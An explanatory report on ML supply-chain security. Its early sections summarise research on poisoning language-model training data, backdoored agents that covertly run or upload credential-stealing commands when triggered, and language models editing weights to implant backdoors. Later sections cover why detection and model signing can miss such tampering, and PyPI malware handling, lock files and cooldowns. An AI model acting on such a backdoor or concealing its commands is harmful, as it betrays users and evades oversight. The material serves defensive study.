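| Parameters | Training data, in text tokens | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
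| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier research had used a rate of 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

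The low number matters most for an attacker who can change only part of a stored dataset, since 250 altered documents are much easier to overlook than 155,000. It matters less when malicious code runs inside the training job, because the code can alter any number of examples as the script reads them.

Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, and Anthropic limited the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch to German, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as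 stealing data.

### Later studies of poisoned data

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

The backdoor survived the clean training. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Poison written as ordinary prose worked much better than poison written as fake conversations, which makes it harder to filter out.

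At that rate the data contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. This supports the doubts about applying the 250-document figure to complex behaviour. But the test was a single training run with the weaker trigger, and in a run with 20 times as much poison the backdoor worked slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts.

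The studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable after further training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poison that made models favour one named thing over another. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, its smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and its two largest kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger, because ordinary training examples rarely contain the trigger. The models in both studies were far smaller than today's leading ones.

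Adding clean data can even make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples were meant to make a model answer in German when a prompt mentioned Michael. A model trained on 5,000 of these examples alone never did so, but adding 100,000 clean examples to the training data raised the rate to 72%. An investigator who tests suspicious examples by themselves could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

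### Editing the weights directly

A thief with only a hub write token, and so no access to the training job, can still download the finished model, change its weights and upload it again. This no longer requires much expertise. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five general-purpose language models to insert backdoors into other models by editing the weights. The editing models could not run the target model or see examples of its task.

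One target was a language model with about 494 million parameters that sorted news articles into four categories. GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 of its parameters, about 0.02%, to add a backdoor meant to make the model label any article containing a trigger word as sports. The backdoor worked on all 1,710 test articles, while accuracy on normal articles fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%.

The other four editing models failed on this target, though all five succeeded on a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues had no complete record of failed requests, so the success rate per attempt is unknown. They tested only classification and did not try to detect the altered models.

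Direct editing is older than this study. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadEdit, a specialised method that needs only about 15 examples. An attacker using a general-purpose model needs neither examples nor a specialised method.

### What detection can find

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of detecting a backdoor. They fine-tuned agents to work normally until the date reached 2026, and from then on to add a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The agents added the command on at least 99.6% of requests and almost never mentioned it in their replies.

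| Method | What a defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before the agent runs it | The agent's commands | Caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Make the agent's output more random and watch for odd commands | The weights | At the highest setting, poisoned agents produced the malicious command on 2–4% of ordinary requests; a clean agent never did |
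| Measure how far the weights have moved from the original model | A clean model trained in the same way | The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times as big in the poisoned agents |
| Run standard safety and factual benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model | No reliable difference |

The first two results are less impressive than they look because all the attacks used the same malicious command, and in the second test the researchers knew which command to look for.

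The attacker in this study was the model's publisher, so a user would have trouble getting a clean model for the third test. An organisation whose own training job was compromised could get one more easily, because it has the data and the training script and can rerun the job on a clean machine, provided that its stored data is intact. Two clean runs can produce different weights, however, so a difference alone would not prove tampering.

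The benchmarks missed the backdoor because they measure ordinary behaviour and do not contain the trigger. An attacker who adds a good backdoor therefore has little need to falsify evaluation results. False scores would be more useful for hiding a general loss of quality or persuading a company to discard a good model.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of one model, and none reliably acquired this backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, which is more than the 250-document study might suggest. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the malicious command often appeared without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

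### How many hub tokens are exposed

People also leak hub tokens by accident, and some of these tokens could be used to alter models. In November 2023 Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub and found 1,681 working hub tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, according to SecurityWeek. Hugging Face said it had invalidated them (TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*).

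In a newer survey, the company Truffle Security searched public datasets on the Hugging Face hub and found 221,303 working credentials, including 787 hub tokens (Ayrey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*).

| Survey | Where it looked | Working hub tokens | Able to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso Security, 2023 | Hugging Face and GitHub | 1,681 | 655 (39%) |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | Public datasets on Hugging Face | 787 | 237 (30%) |

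The surveys covered different places, so the lower total does not show that leaks have become rarer. In the newer survey, 70 tokens had administrator rights over an organisation. One write token belonged to an administrator of several organisations that publish training data, and it was in one of those organisations' datasets.

Most of the hub tokens that Truffle Security could trace had leaked elsewhere before someone copied them into a dataset along with other text from the web. Hugging Face emails people who upload a working secret, but it automatically revokes hub tokens only for organisations on its Enterprise plan. The survey found no working PyPI tokens. Ayrey presents tampering with models as a possibility but reports no case of it.

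Other counts are less useful for this question. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that more than 64% of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, but that figure covers secrets of all kinds. GitGuardian also counted over 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys, but did not report how many of the keys worked or had write access. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 2,934 different tokens in the source code of 3,209 applications hosted on Hugging Face, including some for other services.

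These surveys show that many people use write tokens, often for jobs that may only need read access. None of the surveys measures theft by malicious packages.

### How model signing works

A signature can reveal changes made to a model after its owner signed it. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has a model-signing format that uses a manifest, which is a list of the model's files with a cryptographic hash of each. The manifest can list the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, and one signature protects the whole list. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that can sign models with the same kind of temporary keys that PyPI attestations use.

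The signing program creates the manifest when the model is ready for deployment, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. That is too late if something has already altered the model. In this invented example, a training job signs its own model and one of its packages is malicious:

1. Training ends. An honest copy of the weights would have a hash beginning `3fa1`.
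2. The malicious package changes some weights while the script saves them. The hash of the saved file begins `9c40`.
3. The signing program reads the saved file, puts `9c40` in the manifest and signs the manifest with the job's identity.
4. The job uploads the model and its signature.
5. A user downloads the model, calculates `9c40` and finds that it matches the manifest. The signature is valid and comes from the expected organisation.

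The user's check is correct, but it certifies the altered file. Nobody ever calculated `3fa1`, so there is no honest hash to compare.

If a thief later uses a hub token to replace the weights with a file whose hash begins `77be`, the check fails. The thief could sign a new manifest, but with a different identity. Users therefore have to specify whose signature they expect, which Sigstore's tool lets them do. They also have to reject unsigned models, since the thief could delete the signature.

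Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the public signature log for unexpected entries. This could expose someone misusing an organisation's identity, but it would not expose the altered model in the example, because the organisation expected that job to sign a model.

### What a separate signing job adds

An organisation can instead sign models in a separate job that installs none of the training packages. Malicious code in the training job then cannot use the signing identity directly, for example to sign a second model that nobody has seen.

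The signing job can also refuse to sign pickle files and unexpected Python code. A fine-tuned model often keeps the original model's tokenizer and chat template, so the job can compare their hashes with those of known copies. It can also rerun the evaluations on a clean machine, which would catch false scores from the training job.

| Tampering | The training job signs | A separate job signs |
|---|---|---|
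| Altered training examples or weights | valid signature | valid signature, unless the new evaluations reveal a problem |
| Altered tokenizer or chat template | valid signature | the job can refuse to sign if the file should match a known copy |
| False evaluation results | valid signature | the new evaluations can reveal them |
| Files replaced on the hub after signing | the user's check fails | the user's check fails |

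Tampering with newly trained weights is the hardest kind to fix, because those weights have no known correct hash. Rebuilding a package independently can show that it was altered, but this is much less practical for a model. Training it again may be very expensive, and the new weights may not match exactly even if neither run was tampered with.

Signing the dataset as well would reveal changes to the stored copy. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that signatures on model files do not show where the training data came from, and proposes a chain of signed statements from the data to the model's output. Malicious code could still alter the examples after the job had checked them and loaded them into memory.

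### Whether this has happened

The published investigations of the torchtriton, Ultralytics, LiteLLM, Lightning and agent-framework attacks do not report altered model weights. The Lightning malware came closest to having the access needed to alter them, because it ran inside training scripts, but its known purpose was to steal credentials and spread.

These investigations mostly examined packages and stolen keys, and seldom the models later trained on affected machines. A model with a well-hidden backdoor would probably have passed its usual tests, so its owner would have had little reason to look further.

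## How malicious packages are found and removed

Because PyPI relies on outside researchers to find malware, the search starts when users can already download a release.

### From upload to removal

A malicious upload typically goes through these steps:

1. The attacker uploads a file. PyPI checks its name and format but not what the code does.
2. Outside scanners learn of the upload from PyPI's public feeds, download the file and examine it.
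3. If a scanner raises an alarm, a researcher reads the code and reports the package to PyPI.
4. An administrator reviews the report and quarantines the package, or several credible reports trigger the quarantine automatically.
5. The administrator deletes the package or clears it.
6. PyPI or an outside group publishes an advisory naming the affected versions.

Two programs can sometimes read the same archive differently, so a scanner might examine harmless files while the installer unpacks malicious ones. PyPI (2026) has made its format checks on uploads stricter to reduce this risk.

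Any logged-in user can report a project by clicking a button on its page, a feature announced in PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). Trusted reporters can also submit reports from their own software through a restricted interface (PyPI, 2024).

Before August 2024, PyPI administrators dealt with malicious projects mainly by deleting them, which is very hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a reversible alternative. Installers cannot find a quarantined project and its owner cannot change it, but an administrator can restore it. In the first few months, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, whose owner had broken PyPI's rule against obfuscated code (code made deliberately hard to read) and then fixed the violation.

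Administrators had chosen those 140 projects themselves, so the low error rate is weak evidence of how accurate automatic quarantine would be. PyPI considered quarantining a project automatically after reports from two trusted reporters, or from one trusted reporter and one ordinary user. All reports from ordinary users would together have counted as one, so nobody could have taken down a genuine project with fake accounts alone. PyPI was using an automatic system by March 2026, though its rules may differ from this early idea.

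The 2024 version of quarantine covered whole projects, so using it on a popular package would also have blocked the clean releases. PyPI can apparently now block a single release, since the agent-framework attacker uploaded 1.26.2 after PyPI quarantined 1.26.1.

Very few people do this work. In May 2026, PyPI had one full-time safety engineer, helped by volunteer administrators, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. In 2023, most responses took up to about eight hours (PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report*, 2023). These times start when someone reports a package, so they don't include the time the malware went unnoticed.

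Removing a package from a registry does not remove it from machines that already have it, so teams also need advisories. A team can compare its lock files and container images with a public list such as OpenSSF's Malicious Packages repository, which covers several registries. This works only if the advisory names the right package, which was a problem in the Lightning case.

### How detectors work

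| Method | What it examines | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and name rules | The package's name, description, age and owner | Look-alike packages | A hijacked genuine package keeps its good name and history |
| Static code patterns | The code, without running it | Copies and variants of known malware | Harmless packages use many of the same functions |
| Running in isolation | What the package does in a sandbox, a sealed-off test machine | Code that decrypts itself when it runs | The malware may wait for conditions that the sandbox lacks |
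| Comparison | Differences from the previous release or the source repository | Malicious changes to a genuine package | A new project has no earlier release |
| Language models | The code, sometimes with other evidence | Suspicious behaviour that no rule describes | False alarms, and answers that vary between runs |

The simplest static detectors search for exact copies of known malicious files. Broader ones flag suspicious combinations, such as code that reads environment variables and then contacts a server. A harmless script that reads `HF_TOKEN` and uploads a model does the same thing, so many detectors use machine learning to weigh hundreds of features instead of relying on one rule.

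Comparing a release with earlier ones is especially useful for detecting hijacked packages. LiteLLM 1.82.8, for example, had a startup hook that earlier releases lacked. Comparison can also help detect look-alikes. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, examined `aiohappyeyeball`, which contained a file of unreadable binary data. The analyst compared the package with the genuine one it imitated and found unfamiliar lines of code, which led back to the disguised file.

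Language models can describe what unfamiliar code does, but they may reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations rarely tested whether models could identify the behaviour that made a package malicious. This matters because PyPI's administrators need evidence they can check quickly.

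### The false-alarm rate PyPI could accept

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and switched it off two years later because it produced too many false alarms. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher about what a usable scanner would need. Their study, *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, was later published as *Bad Snakes*.

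PyPI's administrators considered even a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high and wanted at most 0.001%. PyPI had about 20,000 new releases a week at the time, so a rate of 0.01% would have meant two false alarms a week, and 0.001% would have meant one every five weeks. The administrators were willing to spend only about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At a minute each, the 20 or so malicious packages they removed every week already took all of that time.

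Vu and colleagues tested PyPI's scanner and two others on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. PyPI's scanner, which examined only the installation script, flagged 59% of the malicious packages, 33% of the popular ones and 15% of the random ones. When the researchers ran its rules on every Python file, it flagged 86% of the malicious packages but 94% of the popular ones. Popular packages contain much more code, so a crude rule has more chances to match something.

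The administrators were not very worried about missing some malware, because many malicious packages had almost no real downloads. That was reasonable when most malware came in new, obscure packages, but it is less so now that attackers hijack packages such as LiteLLM.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning detector on 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days, at least 216 of which were malicious. *MalGuard* (2025) tested another machine-learning detector on 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks.

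| Detector and setting | Malicious items found | False alarms | Known malicious items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, 0.1% false positives allowed | 92 | 81 | 124 |
| Montaruli and colleagues, 1% allowed | 180 | 781 | 36 |
| *MalGuard* | 113 | 31 | unknown |

The stricter setting avoids 700 false alarms but misses more than half of the known malware. Any malware that neither the detectors nor the public databases had found counts as harmless in this test, so the real detection rates are probably lower.

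Reviewing every alarm under the stricter setting would take about 33 minutes a week, more than the 20 that administrators were willing to spend in 2022. Montaruli and colleagues argue that the setting would suit PyPI because reviewing the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, but an administrator cannot tell which alarms are false before reading them.

Detectors usually perform better on prepared test data than on live uploads. At a 1% false positive rate, an earlier version of the same detector caught 95% of the malware in a standard collection but only about 69% in an 80-day sample from PyPI. It caught 24% after the researchers automatically rewrote the malicious code to avoid detection. Training the detector on rewritten examples raised this to 87%, but only against the same kinds of rewriting.

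The results in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) need the same caution. Its detector, PyGuard, combines a language model with patterns learned from other tools' mistakes. It was 99.5% accurate and produced two false alarms, compared with about 2,000 from existing tools. In real use, it found 219 previously unreported malicious packages. This is better evidence that it works outside the laboratory, but the count alone is not enough to tell how many it missed.

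Whether an alert is a false alarm is also partly a matter of judgement. Of the 31 false alarms in *MalGuard*, 25 were users' test programs and six were pranks. By contrast, JFrog's *Multi-Stage Malware Attack on PyPI* described a package as an attack, and a security team later told the company that it had published the package as an internal test. The scanner correctly flagged the code, even though the publisher meant no harm.

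### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that is rarely wrong about any one package can produce mostly false alarms, because so few packages are malicious. This is called the base-rate problem. If there are M malicious packages and B harmless ones, and the detector flags a share d of the malicious ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then:

share of alarms that are true = dM ÷ (dM + fB)

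PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. This example assumes 750, of which five are malicious, and that the detector catches four of the five. Nobody knows the true number of malicious projects, but five a day is plausible. ReversingLabs detected 891 cases of malware on PyPI in 2025, or 2.4 a day, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Montaruli and colleagues counted 216 malicious releases, or almost six a day.

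With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags about 7.5 of the 745 harmless projects each day. Only 4 of its 11.5 daily alarms, or 35%, are correct. With a rate of 0.1%, it raises less than one false alarm a day, and 84% of its alarms are correct.

The result depends on the assumed number of malicious projects a day. At the 1% rate, about 10% of alarms would be true with one malicious project a day, and 69% with 20. A stricter setting also usually catches less malware. If the detector caught only 43% of the malware at the 0.1% rate, as in the live test, 74% of its alarms would be true, but it would miss almost three of the five malicious projects.

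Checking only new projects would have missed the attacks on LiteLLM, Lightning and agent-framework, which all came in new releases of existing projects. Scanning every release, or every file, is far more work. The table keeps the number of malicious items at five to show only the effect of the extra harmless ones.

| What the detector scans | Items a day | False alarms a day at 1% | True share at 1% | False alarms a day at 0.1% | True share at 0.1% |
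|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 750 | 7.5 | 35% | 0.7 | 84% |
| Every release | 2,500 | 25 | 14% | 2.5 | 62% |
| Every file | 10,700 | 107 | 4% | 10.7 | 27% |

The number of releases comes from Montaruli and colleagues' sample, and the number of files comes from PyPI's total for 2025. Both may now be too low. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, put new projects at more than 900 a day.

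A company has an easier task because it needs to check only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues tried their detector on 584 packages that a large software company depends on. Those packages had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. At a setting that had caught 91% of the known malware on PyPI, the detector produced 46 false alarms, slightly more than one a day. None of the packages was attacked during that time, so the test did not measure how many real attacks the company would have caught.

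### How long removal takes

| Attack in 2026 | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx, March | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM, October | just under 1 h 20 min, until LiteLLM noticed | about 25 min | about 1 h 44 min |
| agent-framework, November | unknown | unknown | about 45 min for both releases |

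The March times come from PyPI, whose LiteLLM figures add up to a minute less than the total because of rounding. The October total comes from Cornelißen (2026), *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, and Jensen and Wang give the time when LiteLLM noticed. The agent-framework total is the exposure period Aikido reported.

In March, 13 users reported LiteLLM to PyPI. The bug that crashed FutureSearch's laptop probably helped, because users have nothing to report when malware runs unnoticed. Poireault (2026) writes in *TeamPCP Targets Telnyx Package in Latest Software Supply Chain Attack* that the security companies Socket and Endor Labs discovered the malicious Telnyx releases. Trusted reporters then triggered an automatic quarantine, but this took 45 minutes longer than the response to the LiteLLM reports. This may be because an automatic system that needs several reports has to wait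 for the last one.

The later attacks ended sooner, but four cases are too few to show a trend. The three packages involved were also well known or belonged to established companies, so more people were likely to notice a problem than with an obscure package.

Quarantine cannot recover credentials that a stealer has already sent out. According to Martin, the October attacker was trying out stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the upload, more than two hours after the package came off PyPI. PyPI also has no control over copies elsewhere, such as LiteLLM's malicious container images, which, according to Cornelißen, included the one tagged `latest`.

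For users, the practical lesson is that a cooldown of even one day would have kept all of these releases off their machines.

### Malware that scanners miss

A cooldown helps only if somebody finds the malware before the waiting period ends. In December 2026 the security company Island reported eight malicious packages from a campaign that had been active since 25 September, almost ten weeks earlier. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes how the attacker defeated several kinds of detector at once.

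The packages were small general-purpose tools, not training libraries or model-serving software, and worked in pairs published from different PyPI accounts. One package in the latest pair, `mailreader`, could read email, but it also contained an encrypted malicious program inside a pickle file disguised as a configuration file. The other package, `confext`, contained the code that loaded the file. A scanner that examined either package alone would have found only half of the attack, and loading a pickle file is too common in Python to be good evidence of malware.

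The program also stayed encrypted unless the running Python process had already loaded a particular part of `requests`, a popular package for contacting websites, because the malware derived its decryption key from the name of that part. A developer's real project might well load `requests` first, but a sandbox that imported `mailreader` by itself would not, so the malware would have done nothing there.

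Once unlocked, the malware installed a startup hook that stayed after the user removed the package. The hook fetched more code from a public storage service, where the attacker could change it at any time. The last stage ran on Linux, so a training machine that loaded the packages in the right order would also have been at risk, though The Hacker News names no victims.

Delayed downloads like this are a problem for any scanner because the uploaded package does not contain the most harmful code. The attacker can leave a harmless program at the download address for the first few days, when scanners are most likely to run the package, and later replace it with a malicious one. A scanner can still flag the code that downloads and runs a program, but some legitimate packages also download components when they first run.

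Attackers can also put the malware in a compiled program. Compilation turns readable source code into machine instructions, which a detector built for Python source cannot analyse. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that attackers used this method in September against MemoryOS, a genuine package that gives AI agents a long-term memory. The malicious version installed compiled Go programs that stole developers' secrets.

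Comparing each release with the previous one is a more promising way to find malicious packages than banning compiled files from PyPI, since PyTorch and many other training libraries depend on those files for speed. A package written entirely in Python has little reason to start including a compiled program, so such a change is suspicious. The comparison reveals much less about libraries that already include large compiled files, because those files change with every release.

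## Protecting installs, build systems and training jobs

PyPI can take hours to remove a malicious release, so people who install packages need protection in the meantime. Some controls keep the release off a machine, and others limit what it can steal once it gets in.

### Lock files and hashes

The simplest precaution is to require an exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. In the earlier example, requiring tinyclock 1.7 keeps out a malicious 1.8. Many developers get the version numbers from `pip freeze`, which lists the name and version of every installed package. PyPI warns that this output is not a lock file because it has no hashes. An attacker can add a file to a release later, and a version number alone does not rule out that file.

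To make a lock file, a tool such as uv resolves the dependencies once and records the hash of every file it may install. On each later install, uv hashes each file it downloads and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash, before any of the package's code can run. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) points out that this check works even if an attacker breaks into PyPI's own servers or impersonates them with a forged certificate.

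pip can make the same check using hashes in a requirements file. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a single hash in the file switches the check on for everything, including indirect dependencies. If the developer lists hashes for five of the six packages in the example and forgets tinyclock, pip stops with an error. The rule is strict because an attacker needs only one unchecked package. Since version 26.2 users can relax it, for example to install from a local folder, and pip then checks only the packages that have hashes. The hashes that PyPI sends with its downloads do not count, since anyone who controlled the server could change them too.

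A hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody recorded it. If a team updates its lock file while a malicious release is on PyPI, the tool records the malicious file's hash and every later check succeeds. For a team that updates all its packages at a random time once in every interval, the chance of this is:

chance = time the malicious release is available ÷ interval between updates

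The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were available for 152 minutes. A team that updated its lock file daily had about an 11% chance of picking one up, and a team that updated weekly had a 1.5% chance. A CI job that installed the newest LiteLLM every hour was certain to get one.

Lock files also delay security fixes until the next update, and somebody has to create them in the first place. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that automatically generating lock files for repositories that lacked them worked for over 96% of Rust repositories but only 19.1% of Python ones, mainly because Python projects use so many different build tools. An old training project may therefore need some manual work.

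Pinning only direct dependencies is a poor substitute for a lock file, which covers indirect dependencies as well. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates on npm and found that pinning direct dependencies did not reduce exposure to malicious releases in projects with 498 or more dependencies, and could increase it. The paper attributes the increase to the way npm resolves dependencies. The result may not carry over to Python, because npm can install several versions of one package side by side and pip cannot.

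### PyPI's 14-day rule

PyPI's rule against adding files to releases more than 14 days old ended a practice some projects relied on. For example, when a new version of Python came out, MarkupSafe's developers added wheels for it to their existing release instead of publishing a new one.

In the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, William Woodruff described in January 2024 how a wheel added to a release after publication could displace even an existing wheel, because an installer prefers the one that most specifically matches the machine. He did not consider this a significant attack route at the time, and the discussion stalled until the LiteLLM attack revived it.

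The developers then counted the projects that a time limit on adding files to a release would affect. Since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects had added a file 14 days or more after a release, and 2,478 had done so after a day or more. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, according to PyPI, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. A one-day limit would have protected users better but disrupted almost twice as many projects.

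The rule leaves a two-week gap. If tunekit 2.1 came out on 1 June, an attacker with a publishing token could still add a wheel on 11 June. Pinning the version number alone would not keep that wheel out, but requiring a hash recorded before 11 June would. A three-day cooldown in uv would also help by hiding the new wheel until 14 June, because uv counts the age of each file, not of the release. PyPI advises users not to rely on the 14-day rule yet, since installers cannot check whether a release is closed.

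### Pinning the build tools

A Python lock file does not cover the GitHub Actions that a workflow uses. The Trivy attackers exploited workflows that referred to actions by tag, which can be moved to a different commit. The safe alternative is to refer to each action by its commit hash, which always points to the same code.

Few Python projects identify the components of their GitHub Actions workflows by commit hash. In a sample of 222 Python workflows, *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 2.7% identified any component this way, while 96.4% used tags. The Trivy attack may have changed habits since then.

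A component can also download another program when it runs, and the commit hash does not cover that program. Schütze therefore recommends checking what each component downloads and verifying the hash of each file. GitHub began previewing a lock file for workflows in October 2026. The lock file includes components that other components use, but many tools do not support it yet.

### Permitted indexes and internal mirrors

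Assigning each package to one index prevents dependency confusion. An organisation can go further by running an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages, and blocking its build machines from contacting PyPI. This setup also protects a developer who types `pip install` without special settings. Eric Paulsen of Coder recommended it to Markovic after the agent-framework attack.

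Somebody has to approve the packages. The company trial by Montaruli and colleagues produced few false alarms, which suggests that the scanning itself adds little work. Developers may be more annoyed by waiting for approval of a package they want to try.

A mirror that copies PyPI automatically can be more dangerous than PyPI if it copies additions but not removals. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages in the major public mirrors, with over 200,000 downloads in total.

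A mirror can also interfere with cooldowns. If it does not pass on upload times, uv treats its files as unavailable while a cooldown is in force, according to Astral. An administrator can exempt the mirror, but then the cooldown no longer protects anyone who installs from it.

### How cooldowns work

With a three-day cooldown, an installer ignores any file uploaded less than three days ago and chooses the newest of the rest. If PyPI removes a malicious release within three days of its upload, the installer never installs it.

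*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) traces how support for cooldowns spread. uv has accepted a relative delay such as "1 week" since December 2025. pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date, which is more useful for repeating an old installation than for security because it does not move forward. According to its *Announcement*, pip 26.1 added delays in days. Users have to turn on the cooldown in both tools.

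PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine. A setting in one project would not have covered the editor plugin that installed LiteLLM on FutureSearch's laptop.

Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, works at an earlier stage by proposing dependency updates that a project's developers can accept or reject. Since July 2026 it has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, but it proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The delay doesn't protect a CI job that runs `pip install litellm` directly, because that command doesn't use Dependabot.

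Before the default changed, few projects had chosen a cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had set a cooldown, most commonly of seven days. Of the 75 projects that gave only security reasons, 43 were responding to a warning from a tool that checks their settings, which suggests that defaults and warnings matter more than individual judgement. None of the 135 gave up cooldowns entirely during the study.

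### The case for waiting

| Malware | Time on PyPI | Installs a 1-day delay protects | Installs a 3-day delay protects | Installs a 7-day delay protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | all | all | all |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | all | all | all |
| `torchtriton`, December 2022 | about 5 days | the first day's | the first 3 days' | all |
| The packages Island reported in December 2026 | up to almost 10 weeks | the first day's | the first 3 days' | the first week's |
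| A stealer of Amazon cloud keys | 3 years 8 months | the first day's | the first 3 days' | the first week's |

The last row comes from *CHASE* (2026). That package was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads.

Other reviews also favour waiting. Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and found that eight were noticed in less than a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Woodruff concluded a cooldown would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 widely reported incidents and finds that a cooldown could have prevented most of them.

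These samples probably overstate how well cooldowns work. Attacks become prominent when they hit popular packages, where people notice problems quickly, and the samples cannot include attacks that nobody has found. The 80 to 90% is therefore best read as an estimate for hijacked popular packages, not for malware in general. The estimate is still useful because typosquatting checks and careful choice of packages do not stop those hijacks.

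Using new releases immediately carries considerable risk. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

### Objections to cooldowns

The most practical objection to cooldowns is that they delay security fixes. Dependabot exempts these fixes, but only once somebody has published an advisory, so a fix released without one is still delayed. Users of pip and uv can override the cooldown for an urgent fix, but they have to hear about it first. PyPI therefore recommends combining a cooldown with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, lifts the delay automatically if the version in the lock file has an advisory, and Python's installers could do the same.

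Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how much the delay matters. One argued that attackers can now use language models to turn a published fix into an attack very quickly, and another that most vulnerabilities are irrelevant to most installations. The answer depends on the machine. A training job that accepts no connections from outside can usually wait three days for a fix, but a public model-serving gateway may not be able to.

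Cooldowns are also weak against malware that takes a long time to be discovered, as the table shows. GitHub acknowledges that they do little against dormant backdoors. A longer delay, such as the 21 days that the security company Snyk uses for its automatic upgrades, would help somewhat, but no practical delay would have stopped the stealer that went undetected for more than three years.

Paterson (2026) also objects to cooldowns on moral grounds in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. Paterson argues that if cooldowns work because other people install a release first and get hacked, those people are unpaid testers, and that if everybody waited, nobody would discover the malware. Woodruff replied in carlana's forum thread of the same name that security companies find the malware, and that they look for it as soon as a file appears because they profit from being first, citing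 Trivy and LiteLLM as attacks that scanners found.

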